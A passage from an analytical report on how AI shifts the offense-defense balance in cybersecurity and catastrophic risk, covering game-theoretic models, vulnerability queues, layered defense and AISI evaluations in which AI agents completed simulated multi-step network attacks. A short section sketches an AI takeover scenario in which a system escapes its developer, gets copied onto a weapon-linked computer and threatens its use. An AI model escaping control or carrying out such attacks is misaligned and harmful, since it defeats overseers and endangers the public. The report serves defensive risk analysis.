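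Defenses that work against several kinds of attack also help. Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn extend the Lotto game to cover them. Suppose an attacker has one unit of resources for tricking employees and one for breaking into software, and the defender has one unit of staff training and four of software security. If each defense works against only one kind of attack, their formula gives the defender a 40 percent chance of stopping both attacks. If both defenses worked equally well against either attack, the defender could put 2.5 units against each, and its chance would rise to 60 percent.

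The assumption that one breach means total loss matters most. If the defender loses only the targets that are breached, the number of targets drops out of the formula, and a defender with ten times the attacker's resources keeps 95 percent of the value whether it has 20 targets or 2,000. Most crime does this kind of limited damage, but a contagious pathogen does not, because the first infected city exposes the rest.

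The ability to recover from breaches reduces harm without necessarily reducing attacks. In Kovenock and Roberson's model, if both sides care only about lasting damage and the defender can undo nine breaches in ten, the stakes fall by 90 percent for both. The attacker then strikes and breaks in as often as before, but both sides spend a tenth as much and a tenth as many breaches do lasting harm.

The order in which the two sides move can matter as much as their budgets. In the example, an attacker who could see each day's defenses would always win with half its budget. Arce and colleagues argue that it is unrealistic to assume the attacker sees the defenses first, because defenders of borders, computer networks and transport can usually hide them or change them at random. This is less true of software, because an attacker can buy or download the same program and search it for flaws in private.

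If the defender moves second, it only has to match the attack in one place, so a budget equal to the attacker's is enough. Fire departments rely on this advantage, since a city doesn't need a fire engine outside every house. The defender loses this advantage if it notices the attack too late, or if moving its resources takes longer than the attack. OpenAI's agents finished their attack on Hugging Face in about three days, while a new vaccine takes months to reach most people.

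## What happens when both sides grow stronger

In the General Lotto game, doubling both sides' budgets doesn't change the defender's chance, which depends only on the ratio between the budgets. In many real conflicts the totals matter too, and AI is likely to make both sides stronger at once. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked how the balance changes as both sides invest more. They count better tools as investment, since a program that finds software flaws ten times faster is worth roughly as much as ten times the staff.

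An attacker who needs $3 million to beat a $1 million defense may need more than $6 million to beat a $2 million one. For example, a wall along half a border stops hardly anyone, because invaders walk around it, so the second half of the wall is worth far more than the first. France built the Maginot Line, a string of fortifications, along part of its eastern border but not along its border with Belgium, partly because of the cost, and Germany exploited the gap in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have fared better if both countries had spent twice as much.

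Their contest success function is broader than the ones in the budget games. It gives the attacker's expected success, E[S], for any attacker investment A and defender investment D. S can be a win or a loss, or an amount such as the number of soldiers who break through. OD-scaling means that E[S] first rises and later falls as A and D grow in a fixed ratio.

### Why the attacker gains first

Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate the pattern with an invasion across a border that has ten possible points of attack. One unit of force is the most that can usefully fight at a single point, and the attacker needs more than a 2:1 advantage to break through. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly, while the attacker packs as many as it can into a few points. Their formula gives these results when the two armies are the same size:

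| Units on each side | Defending units at each point | Attacking units that break through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 |

When both armies are small, the border is thinly guarded, so adding troops to both sides mostly helps the attacker, who can send more through the gaps. But the attacker can fit at most one unit at any point on the border. Breaking through takes more than a 2:1 advantage, so the attacker can't do it once the defender has half a unit at every point.

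The Allies came close to this limit in Normandy in 1944. They had misled the German army about where they would land, forcing it to spread out, but their own troops were already getting in each other's way on Sword Beach. With much larger armies on both sides, Germany could have defended every plausible landing site more easily.

Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that together guarantee OD-scaling, though it can also occur without them:

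- Local defense superiority: where the defender protects a point as fully as possible, an attack on that point achieves almost nothing.
- Defensive saturation: with enough investment, the defender can protect every point that fully.
- Gap exploitation: at some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to find at least one point where it is much stronger than the defender.
- Aggregative success: the whole attack fails if it fails at every point, and achieves something if it succeeds at one.

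Aggregative success is nearly the same as the weakest-link asymmetry. Defenders could therefore still win despite the asymmetry if they reach saturation. People disagree mainly about whether defenders can do so against each kind of attack.

### Finding the same software flaws

In their model of cyberattacks, a system contains N flaws, and each unit of effort finds one flaw at random. A flaw becomes a zero-day for the attacker if the attacker finds it and the defender doesn't. The expected number of zero-days is:

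E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first part is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the fraction is the share that the defender has missed. The table uses N = 10 and equal effort. Its last column, which isn't in their paper, gives the chance that the attacker has at least one zero-day if the number of flaws each side finds exactly equals its effort.

| Effort on each side | Expected zero-days | Chance of at least one |
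|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 3 | 2.1 | 99.2% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 99.6% |
| 8 | 1.6 | 97.8% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% |

The expected number of zero-days peaks at 2.5, when each side finds half the flaws, and then declines steadily. The chance that the attacker has at least one hardly changes until the defender finds the last flaw. If a single zero-day were enough for a catastrophe, going from 50 to 90 percent coverage would do very little against an equally capable attacker. It would do far more against a weaker one. If the attacker finds only one flaw, the same improvement cuts the chance of a zero-day from 50 to 10 percent.

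Once the defender finds all ten, it doesn't matter how much the attacker spends, unlike in the budget games, where a richer attacker always does better.

Whether better tools for everyone would help attackers or defenders depends on what share of the N flaws defenders already find, but nobody knows N. In the model, the defender also finds a share D/N of the attacker's flaws, so how often separate groups find the same flaw gives a rough measure of how close defenders are to saturation. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* reports on a 2017 study of dozens of exploits collected by one research group. The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average, and a quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. If that collection was typical, defenders then were far to the left of the peak, where growth on both sides helps attackers. The study covers a period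 before AI systems could search for flaws on a large scale, so today's position may be quite different.

The assumption that each side finds flaws at random is also the one most likely to understate the defender's position. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that highly optimized tools may overlap more in the flaws they find than people searching by hand do. If each side finds five flaws, the attacker has 2.5 zero-days on average when the two lists are unrelated and none when they are identical. If half of the attacker's finds are certain to be on the defender's list and the rest have the usual 50 percent chance, the average is 1.25. Greater overlap could even cancel the attacker's early gain from automation.

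Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, start from the same observation but see a danger in it. People who report a flaw normally keep it secret, often for 90 days, while the software company prepares a repair. That works only if attackers are unlikely to find the flaw in the meantime, and AI agents that cheaply find the same flaws make such a discovery much more likely. The two papers disagree because they treat repair time differently. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a flaw stops being useful to the attacker as soon as the defender finds it. But if defenders need three months to repair the flaw and get the repair to users, an attacker who finds it on the same day has three months to use it. Overlap between the two lists helps defenders only when they can repair flaws quickly.

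### Missiles and drone swarms

More investment does not always end up favoring the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe also consider a warship that fires interceptors at incoming missiles, using a standard formula from research on missile defense:

E[S] = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

Suppose a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of destroying its missile, and every missile that gets through hits the ship. Each missile then has a 4 percent chance of getting through. On average, one missile gets through in an attack of 25, and ten get through in an attack of 250. The ratio of interceptors to missiles is the same in both cases, but the ship is in much greater danger in the larger attack.

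To keep the average at or below one with 250 missiles, the ship would need four interceptors for each missile, or 1,000 in all. An attack by 25 missiles requires 50, so a tenfold larger attack takes twenty times as many interceptors.

Saturation fails here because each interceptor has one chance to hit one missile, and sometimes misses, rather than covering a place that missiles must pass through. A ship could in principle fire enough interceptors to form a wall, but Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is practical, since the interceptors would get in each other's way and might destroy one another. A single ship can also carry only a limited number.

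They are more hopeful, though still uncertain, about large swarms of small drones sent to destroy a target. A defensive drone can hover in one area, coordinate with its neighbors and deal with several attackers in turn, so enough of them might fill the airspace around the target. Larger swarms would then help attackers at first and defenders later. They call this plausible but "far from certain", and it depends on other drones being the main defense. If guns shoot down most of the attackers, the number of defensive drones matters much less.

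In a companion article, *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, Garfinkel and Dafoe limit their claim to changes in quantity, such as a larger swarm or more discovered flaws. They also expect AI to bring new forms of attack, which they consider much harder to predict because both sides have to work out new tactics by trial and error. OD-scaling gives no reason to expect that a new form of attack will eventually favor the defender.

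### When new flaws keep appearing

Garfinkel and Dafoe's general model has only one round, so nothing in it can change over time. They suspect that adding rounds would not change the basic pattern, but say they have not explored this in depth. Their cyberattack model also assumes that nobody introduces new flaws, although programmers add them every day.

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) analyzes attacks on AI systems themselves. In its model, a defender eventually blocks every attack on a finite list if each remaining attack has some minimum chance of discovery in every round, repairs work, and later updates don't undo them. The time needed grows slowly with the length of the list. If the minimum chance is 1 percent, the paper's bound guarantees 99 percent confidence of blocking 1,000 attacks within 1,152 rounds, and a million within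 1,843.

If the list of possible attacks keeps growing, the defender may eventually block every attack without ever blocking them all at once. Suppose one new attack becomes possible each day and the defender blocks it the next day. No attack works for more than a day, but there is always one that works. An attacker who needs only one success can keep looking for the newest attack. When a single success could be catastrophic, the defender therefore has to repair each flaw very soon after it appears.

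Repair can also become the bottleneck. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, treats a company's unrepaired flaws as a queue. If a company receives 20 genuine reports a month and can deal with 50, AI can speed up discovery 2.5 times before the backlog starts to grow. A burst of discovery may exhaust the old flaws and then subside, but new code keeps adding to the queue. In Faghani's simulation of a network with a few highly connected systems and discovery running eight times faster, an index of the damage was 0.66 when the company doubled its repair capacity and 0.83 when it instead weakened the links between its systems by 60 percent.

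### A race between attackers and repairs

Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, combine the repair queue with a population of attackers that grows while a flaw remains open. An attacker who uses a flaw may attract others, for example by selling the method or by leaving traces that others copy. The model has five main rates, which we can read as monthly:

- γ is the number of new flaws that appear.
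- δ is the rate at which the defender discovers each flaw, so a flaw goes unnoticed for 1/δ months on average.
- μ is the number of flaws the defender can repair.
- λ is the rate at which each active attacker attracts another.
- θ is the rate at which each active attacker exploits the flaw and then moves on.

The number of attackers on an open flaw grows at the rate κ = λ − θ. The defender's spare repair rate is μ − γ, the capacity left after keeping up with new flaws. Cosandal and colleagues find that the expected number of exploits per flaw is finite only if both δ and μ − γ are greater than κ. In that case it equals:

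(θλ₀ / κ) × ((g − 1) / κ − 1 / (μ − γ) − 1 / δ)

Here λ₀ is the rate at which attackers arrive without being attracted by others, and

g = δ(μ − γ) / ((μ − γ − κ)(δ − κ))

As κ approaches either defensive rate, a bracket in the denominator approaches zero and the expected number of exploits rises sharply. If the slower defensive rate is 0.2, the chance that a flaw is still open after t months shrinks roughly as e^(−0.2t), while the number of attackers working on it grows as e^(κt). If κ is greater than 0.2, the rare flaws that stay open longest add more and more to the average number of exploits.

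Suppose that γ = 0.3, θ = 0.2, λ = 0.35, δ = 0.2 and μ = 0.5. The attackers' growth rate is 0.15 and both defensive rates are 0.2, so the expected number of exploits per flaw is finite, and equals 60 when λ₀ = 0.5. If AI then raises λ, δ and μ by half, the attackers' growth rate becomes 0.325. The spare repair rate rises to 0.45, but the discovery rate rises only to 0.3, which is below the attackers' growth rate, so the expected number of exploits becomes unbounded. In this example, any equal improvement of more than a third has the same effect.

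In a similar example from Cosandal and colleagues, a system starts with 34 expected exploits per flaw, and that number becomes unbounded after both sides double their capabilities. The defender's main problem shifts from slow repair to slow discovery, so a defender who used AI only to write repairs faster would have improved the wrong part.

Even with an unbounded average, most flaws in the first example become less dangerous, while a few neglected ones become much worse. The average lifetime of a flaw falls from 10 months to about 5.6. A flaw that stays open for exactly the average time attracts about 9 exploits before the change and about 5 after it, even if λ₀ also rises by half. Someone who monitored typical flaws would therefore conclude that security had improved.

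The result also depends on which rates AI changes. Cosandal and colleagues hold γ and θ fixed to isolate the effect of the other rates. But a faster attacker might finish with a flaw sooner, which would raise θ, and AI that writes more software could raise γ. The table shows the results of their formula for the same example, with λ₀ rising alongside λ.

| Rates that rise by half | Attackers' growth rate | Discovery rate | Spare repair rate | Expected exploits per flaw |
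|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 60 |
| λ, λ₀, δ, μ | 0.325 | 0.3 | 0.45 | Unbounded |
| λ, λ₀, δ, μ, θ | 0.225 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 26 |
| All, including γ | 0.225 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 60 |

If attackers also move on faster, equal gains cut the expected number of exploits by more than half. Equal gains can still be dangerous, but the example doesn't show that they usually are.

When every rate rises by the same factor, the number of exploits per flaw stays the same, but the exploits happen faster. Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026) found the same thing in an earlier queue model, described in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*. When they quadrupled the rates of new flaws, exploitation and repair, the distribution of the backlog did not change, but attackers exploited 8.24 flaws per unit of time instead of 2.06, which was 41 percent of new flaws in both cases.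 The unchanged percentage may be reassuring for ordinary crime, but four times as many successes in a year is much worse when a catastrophe requires only one.

The averages are unbounded partly because the model lets a flaw attract an endless number of attackers, which no real flaw can do. Cosandal and colleagues also study a version in which attackers gradually lose interest. The expected number of exploits is then always finite, although it can be large. With λ = 0.5 and interest fading at a rate of 0.1, it can reach about 148 for a flaw that one attacker has found.

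Their assumption about repair times is too favorable to defenders, however, because it makes very long delays extremely rare. Yun and colleagues examined more than 4,400 flaws in 260 open-source projects and found that long delays were much more common than that. With such delays, any steady growth in the number of attackers would make the average unbounded, however good the defender's typical response was. The exact tipping point is therefore unreliable for any real company, but the finding strengthens the warning about a few neglected flaws.

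### The period in between

Both models imply that equal gains for attackers and defenders can hurt defenders at first and help them later. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, this happens because defenders haven't yet found most of the flaws. In the queue model, finding the flaws is not enough, because defenders must also repair them before attackers gather. A defender who uses AI to find every flaw but repairs them at the old pace would reach saturation in the first model and could still be overwhelmed in the second.

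A head start for defenders can avoid some of the danger. In the example with ten flaws, the attacker has 2.1 zero-days on average when both sides have an effort of 3. If both increase their effort to 5, the average rises to 2.5. If the defender goes to 8 while the attacker stays at 3, it falls to 0.6. If the defender reaches 10 before the attacker reaches 8, no zero-days remain for the attacker to find.

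Landolt and colleagues propose creating such a head start by giving defenders a new AI model before releasing it to the public. They argue that releasing it to both sides at once doesn't help defenders, who have to find a flaw, write a repair, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. An attacker only has to find the flaw and build a working exploit, or work out an exploit from the repair. In their game, early access for defenders was the best choice for both the defenders and the AI company across the range of capabilities they considered. A panel of language models estimated those capabilities, so the result is weaker evidence than it would be if they had been measured. Keeping a model from attackers also requires knowing who the defenders are, and a company still running old software is unlikely to be on the list.

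Defenders may also be slower to use the tools they have. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI tools are hard to adopt in critical sectors where reliability is essential, because there are no standard methods for checking their quality. Attackers don't have this constraint, so they can gain more from a model even if both sides download it on the same day.

Neither model predicts how long the dangerous period would last. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare levels of investment but don't say how quickly anyone moves from one to the next. Cosandal and colleagues calculate long-run averages at fixed rates, so their model describes the situation before and after a change, but not the months in between, when a new tool uncovers years of old flaws at once. Placing today's defenders on the curve in either model would require estimates of how many flaws remain undiscovered and how quickly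 attackers gather around one.

Both models also assume that every flaw is equally harmful. A thousand exploits against online shops may do less damage than one against the safety controls of a chemical plant. Defenders with limited time can therefore do better than the models suggest by finding and fixing the flaws in critical systems first, as long as attackers can't reach those systems through less critical ones that haven't been fixed yet.

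## Layers of defense and the steps an attacker must complete

An attacker who breaks into a minor system usually still has to reach a more important one. For example, a hacker who has tricked an employee into opening a malicious file must then learn the network's layout, steal an administrator's password and reach the right machine before copying or destroying any data. Defenders need to notice only one of these steps in time to throw the hacker out.

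The security specialist Richard Bejtlich (2009), in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, described an "intruder's dilemma" in which the defender needs only one sign of the intruder's presence to start responding. A bigger break-in is easier to notice because it leaves signs on more machines. But defenders can find those signs only on computers they can monitor, and Bejtlich noted that security teams often don't control the computers they protect.

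Other people call the same idea the "attacker's dilemma". Guido (2014), in *C2*, a message to a security mailing list, used that phrase differently, to mean that attackers have limited budgets and can't invest equally in every way of breaking in and staying hidden, so defenders can force them into difficult choices.

Three employees of the defense company Lockheed Martin had already worked out a detailed version. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, divided an intrusion into a "kill chain" of seven stages:

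1. Reconnaissance: the attacker chooses and researches a target.
2. Weaponization: the attacker hides malicious code in something harmless-looking, such as a PDF.
3. Delivery: the file reaches the target, for example by email.
4. Exploitation: the code runs, usually by using a software flaw.
5. Installation: the code leaves a back door so that the attacker can return.
6. Command and control: the infected computer contacts the attacker for instructions.
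7. Actions on objectives: the attacker steals, alters or destroys something.

A defense that works at any one stage breaks the chain. Hutchins and colleagues add that repeated attempts help the defender, because attackers reuse tools to save money. In their illustration, a group attacks three times in seven months. In December the defenders block the delivery, study what they caught, and discover a zero-day they had no defense against. In March the group gets past the earlier defenses by changing its file and its delivery method, but it reuses the zero-day, which the defenders now know about. Hutchins and colleagues conclude that such attackers have "no inherent advantage over defenders".

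That conclusion is too strong for catastrophic attacks. The defenders in the illustration survive the first attempt and learn from a group that comes back with some of the same tools. They would learn little from an attacker who tries once and succeeds. Detection can also come down to luck, even for the people who invented the method. When an intruder used valid credentials inside Lockheed Martin's network in 2011, staff first took the person for a new colleague, according to Dark Reading's *How Lockheed Martin's 'Kill Chain' Stopped SecurID Attack* (2013).

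Long attacks give defenders many chances to notice them. If an attack takes 32 steps and defenders have an independent 5 percent chance of noticing each one, the attacker gets through unnoticed 19 percent of the time. At 10 percent per step, the figure is 3 percent. But if the attacker uses a method that the monitoring can't detect at all, extra steps don't make detection more likely.

### The arithmetic of layers

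The same multiplication applies to layered defense, in which an attack must get through several safeguards in sequence. If layer 1 lets through a share b₁ of attempts, layer 2 a share b₂, and so on, and the layers fail independently, then:

chance that one attempt gets through k layers = b₁ × b₂ × … × b_k

Five mediocre layers that each stop 70 percent of attempts together let through 0.3⁵, or about 0.24 percent. An attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 22 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

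Now suppose the layers share a weakness. Perhaps they all accept the same administrator's password, and in 2 percent of attempts the attacker obtains it and passes every layer. The chance of success per attempt rises to about 2.2 percent, and the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds rises to about 90 percent.

| Layers that each stop 70% | At least one success in 100 attempts, independent layers | The same, with a shared weakness in 2% of attempts |
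|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 99% |
| 5 | 22% | 90% |
| 10 | 0.06% | 87% |

Doubling the layers of defense from five to ten almost eliminates the risk if the layers are independent, but hardly changes it if they share a weakness. A defender whose five layers all rely on one password would do much better to remove that password than to buy five more products that rely on it.

The table assumes that each attempt has its own 2 percent chance of finding the shared weakness. If there is instead a 2 percent chance that the weakness exists at all, and every attempt succeeds when it does, the risk with five layers is only 23 percent. Defenders usually don't know which case applies, because they have probably overlooked any weakness that defeats every layer.

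A system also tends to have more than one route into it. Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026), a paper from an industry association, combines layers and routes in one formula:

chance of a breach = 1 − (1 − P₁) × (1 − P₂) × … × (1 − Pₙ)

Each P is the chance of getting through every layer on one route. Three layers that each let through 10 percent of attacks give a P of 0.1 percent, but an attacker who tries 100 such routes has a 9.5 percent chance of a breach.

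Defenders can offset additional routes by adding layers. A fourth layer on all 100 routes would cut the attacker's chance of success from 9.5 percent to 1 percent, enough to cancel out a tenfold increase in routes. But it is difficult to add a layer to every route. In another example from the Cloud Security Alliance, a direct attack on a company's database succeeds once in a billion attempts, while an attack through a developer's poorly protected personal computer succeeds about once in 2,200. Strengthening the database further would barely reduce the overall risk. The paper presents these probabilities as illustrations, but the same reasoning applies whenever the attacker can choose the route.

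### Attackers who retry and never get tired

An attacker needs about 285 attempts for an even chance of getting through all five independent layers. If each attempt costs a skilled team $10,000, the total is $2.85 million. At $168 per attempt, the median cost of an AI agent's successful run in a test described below, the total is about $48,000. Far more people can afford to keep trying at that price, even though the layers are as strong as before.

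Retrying is this cheap only if failure has no consequences. Suppose that after each failed attempt there is a chance r that the defenders learn enough to shut that attacker out for good. If p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, then:

chance that the attacker ever succeeds = p / (p + (1 − p) × r)

With p at 0.24 percent and r at 10 percent, an attacker with unlimited money succeeds 2.4 percent of the time. This calculation supports Hutchins and colleagues' claim that repetition is a liability for the attacker. If r falls to 1 percent, the attacker's success rate rises to 20 percent, so detecting failed attempts can matter as much as blocking them.

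The protection is much weaker against many separate attackers. If 100 of them each have a 2.4 percent chance of succeeding before the defenders shut them out, there is a 91 percent chance that at least one does. To prevent this, defenders have to use what they learn from one attacker to stop the next. David Bianco argues in *How Agentic AI Reshapes Security Economics* that this often works, since defenders who have identified a tool or technique can share its description and block it everywhere. AI might make this easier if many attackers rely on the same predictable model, or harder because a model can rewrite a tool that defenders have learned to recognize.

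Some layers work only by slowing the attacker down. A badly documented network, for instance, contains no real barrier, but a human intruder may spend weeks mapping it and give up. An AI agent doesn't get bored, so such a layer may stop hardly any agents. If three of the five layers are of this kind and stop no agents, the chance of success per attempt rises from 0.24 to 9 percent, and ten attempts give a 61 percent chance of at least one success. A layer that requires a secret the attacker doesn't have, such as a long random encryption key, doesn't weaken in this way.

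Speed creates a similar problem for detection. Bianco thinks the attacker's dilemma still holds against AI agents, which may leave more traces than a careful person and fall for decoys that a person would distrust. But he warns that they can do in minutes what used to take days or weeks and work on hundreds of machines at once. He writes for Splunk, which sells monitoring software, and gives no measurements. Still, a simple example supports his concern. Suppose an attack has 32 evenly spaced steps, and defenders have a 10 percent chance of noticing each one and then need time to stop the attacker.

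| Length of the attack | Time needed to respond | Steps that happen early enough | Chance that the attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 2 hours | 28 | 5% |
| 4 hours | 2 hours | 16 | 19% |
| 2 hours | 2 hours | 0 | 100% |
| 2 hours | 5 minutes | 30 | 4% |

Monitoring is equally good in every row, but the rows differ in whether an alarm leaves time to act. A company that depends on a person reading the alert in the morning therefore gets little benefit from the length of the chain.

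### AISI's simulated attacks

AISI has tested how well AI agents complete long chains of attack steps on simulated company networks, called "ranges". The best-known range, The Last Ones, involves a 20-hour attack with 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. GLM-5.2 completed only part of it.

| Report (2026) | Range | Runs in which the model finished the attack | Defenses |
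|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones (32 steps) | Claude Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 | No active defenders |
| May | The Last Ones | Newer version of Mythos Preview: 6 of 10; GPT-5.5: 3 of 10 | No active defenders |
| May | Cooling Tower (7-step attack on industrial controls) | Newer version of Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 | No active defenders |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11 that ran to the end; GPT-5.6 Sol: none | Automated protection on the computers, but no security team |

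The April result was the first time any model had finished The Last Ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. The May improvement, described in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, came from a later version of the same model. By July, two newer models had come close to completing the whole attack on average, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

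As in Sandberg and Nelson's model, a long chain of steps protects much less against a reliable attacker. If every step were equally hard and independent of the others, an agent that completed each step 90 percent of the time would finish a 32-step attack 3 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it would finish 72 percent of the time. Real steps vary in difficulty, and agents often get stuck on one, but this compounding helps explain how completion rates could go from zero to more than half within months. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on the first two ranges, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and found that agents also got further when they ran longer and used more computing, with no sign of a plateau.

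These tests are weak evidence about the attacker's dilemma, because nobody was trying to catch the agents. The first two ranges also had no defensive software, and the agent would have faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. An agent that finishes 72 percent of its attacks on an unwatched network would finish only 14 percent if defenders had a 5 percent chance of catching and stopping it at each step. The tests also started after the attacker had gained access to the network.

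AISI designed Zero Energy, which it reported on December 1, to be a harder target. It built the range with the security company SpecterOps and did not plant a route for the models to find. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first try, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. In separate tests, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the average success rate on complete attack scenarios rose from 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

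AISI's test also accidentally included a shared weakness. A mistake in the router's settings let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's description of this as a position of "assumed compromise", although the models still had no passwords. Specialists had designed the network to be difficult, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had helped review the design, yet one wrong setting removed part of its defenses. The mistake makes the result weaker evidence of what the models can do against a correctly built network, but it is a good reason to doubt that the layers in real companies are independent.

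Other conditions also favored the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, and a Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off because it did not work well in the simulation. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC said the result provides no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, but that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The results are strong evidence that long chains of attack steps alone no longer protect an unmonitored network, but they don't show how much good monitoring would help. Even the fastest run would have given an attentive security team several hours to respond.

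### When victory in one domain is enough

Some people who worry about an AI system seizing power have raised another problem for layered defense. Layers multiply each other's protection only if an attack has to get through all of them. Defenses in separate domains, such as computer security, biosecurity and protection against physical attack, do not combine this way if winning in one domain is enough to cause a catastrophe, because the attacker can ignore the others.

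Suppose defenders stop 99.9 percent of hacking attempts, 99.9 percent of physical attacks and 90 percent of biological attacks, and an attacker tries each once. The attacker succeeds about 10 percent of the time, almost entirely because of biology. Perfecting the other two defenses would barely change that figure, while stopping 99 percent of biological attacks would cut it to about 1.2 percent.

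The logic is sound, but it depends on what "sufficient" means. Hackers who shut down a country's electricity have succeeded in their domain, but engineers can restart the grid and soldiers still guard the border. A contagious pathogen comes closer to being sufficient alone. The argument is therefore a reason to identify which domains are sufficient and protect those first, but it doesn't show that layers are useless within a domain.

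A takeover in a single domain may also require several steps. In one imagined sequence, an AI system escapes from the company that is training it, persuades somebody to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon, and threatens to use the weapon. Better containment, careful staff and a weapon that needs two people to fire it could each stop this. Better containment would also protect against other plans, because the system has to escape before it can try them.

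### Prevention, response and resilience

Defense can also continue after an attack succeeds. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe three layers that stand between a threat and the end of humanity:

- Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting.
- Response stops it from reaching a global scale.
- Resilience lets some people survive even a global catastrophe.

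For an engineered pandemic, prevention might include screening DNA orders, response might include quarantines and vaccines, and resilience might include food stores and isolated communities that the disease doesn't reach. Extinction happens only if all three layers fail, so their failure probabilities multiply. If prevention fails 10 percent of the time, response fails in 20 percent of those cases, and resilience fails in 1 percent of the cases where both have failed, the chance of extinction is 0.02 percent. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that the risks most likely to cause extinction are those against which all three layers are weak.

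*Defense in depth*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that halving any one of these failure rates halves the chance of extinction, whatever the initial rate, because the rates multiply. Defenders therefore have a reason to improve all three layers, since the first improvements to a neglected layer are often the easiest. They could also offset a tenfold rise in attempts by cutting each of the three failure rates by a factor of about 2.2.

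This works less well if the aim is to prevent millions of deaths rather than extinction. In the example, a global catastrophe happens 2 percent of the time, a hundred times as often as extinction, and resilience in this sense does nothing to prevent it. Better prevention also stops many smaller disasters in which a remote shelter would be no help. Someone who mainly wants to save as many lives as possible would therefore usually spend more on prevention and response than the extinction formula suggests.

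The three layers can also fail together. A pandemic that makes doctors and truck drivers ill weakens both the response and the food supply, and a war could weaken all three layers before an attack begins. Even so, unlike most preventive measures, response and resilience can help when defenders haven't found the weakest link in advance, because hospitals, vaccine factories and food stores are useful whoever the attacker is and whichever route the attack took.

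## Reducing the number of points that need defending

Defenders often choose how many targets they have to protect, though this report has so far treated that number as fixed. A shop that stops taking cash no longer has a till to guard, and a company that deletes its old customer records can't lose them to a thief.

Removing targets can help a defender as much as a much larger budget. In the General Lotto game, a defender with ten times the attacker's budget keeps all its targets 25 percent of the time when there are 20 of them, and 75 percent of the time when there are five. Closing one easy route can also help more than closing many difficult ones. Suppose an attacker can try 100 routes, of which 99 each work 0.1 percent of the time and one works 20 percent of the time. Closing 90 of the difficult routes lowers the chance of a breach only from 28 to 21 percent, while closing the easy one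 lowers it to 9 percent.

Defenders have three main ways to shrink the attack surface:

- They can eliminate a whole class of weakness, so that nobody has to find and repair each instance.
- They can guard a chokepoint, a step that many different attacks must pass through.
- They can use a defense that works the same way whatever the threat is, so that they don't have to predict it.

### Removing a class of software flaws

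Suppose a program sets aside 20 spaces in memory for a customer's name, and somebody enters 200 characters. In older languages such as C and C++, the extra 180 characters overwrite whatever comes next in memory unless the programmer remembered to check the length. An attacker may be able to choose those characters so that the computer runs the attacker's instructions. Memory-safe languages, such as Rust, Java and Kotlin, check for such errors automatically.

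Around 2019, Google began to favor memory-safe languages for new parts of Android. Memory-safety flaws made up 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24 percent in 2024, compared with about 70 percent across the industry, according to Google (2024). *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that in 2025 the share fell below 20 percent for the first time.

The number of memory-safety flaws in Android fell along with their share of all flaws. Dark Reading's *Memory-Safe Code Adoption Has Made Android Safer* (2024) gives 223 for 2019 and a projected 36 for 2024. Combined with Google's percentages, these counts imply that all other flaws rose from about 70 to about 114 a year, while the total roughly halved. Eliminating memory-safety flaws would still leave attackers with other kinds of flaws and with stolen passwords.

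Google achieved this without rewriting most of its old code. Programmers find and repair flaws over time, so older code has fewer of them. If a flaw survives for L years on average, then:

flaws per line after t years = flaws per line in new code × e^(−t/L)

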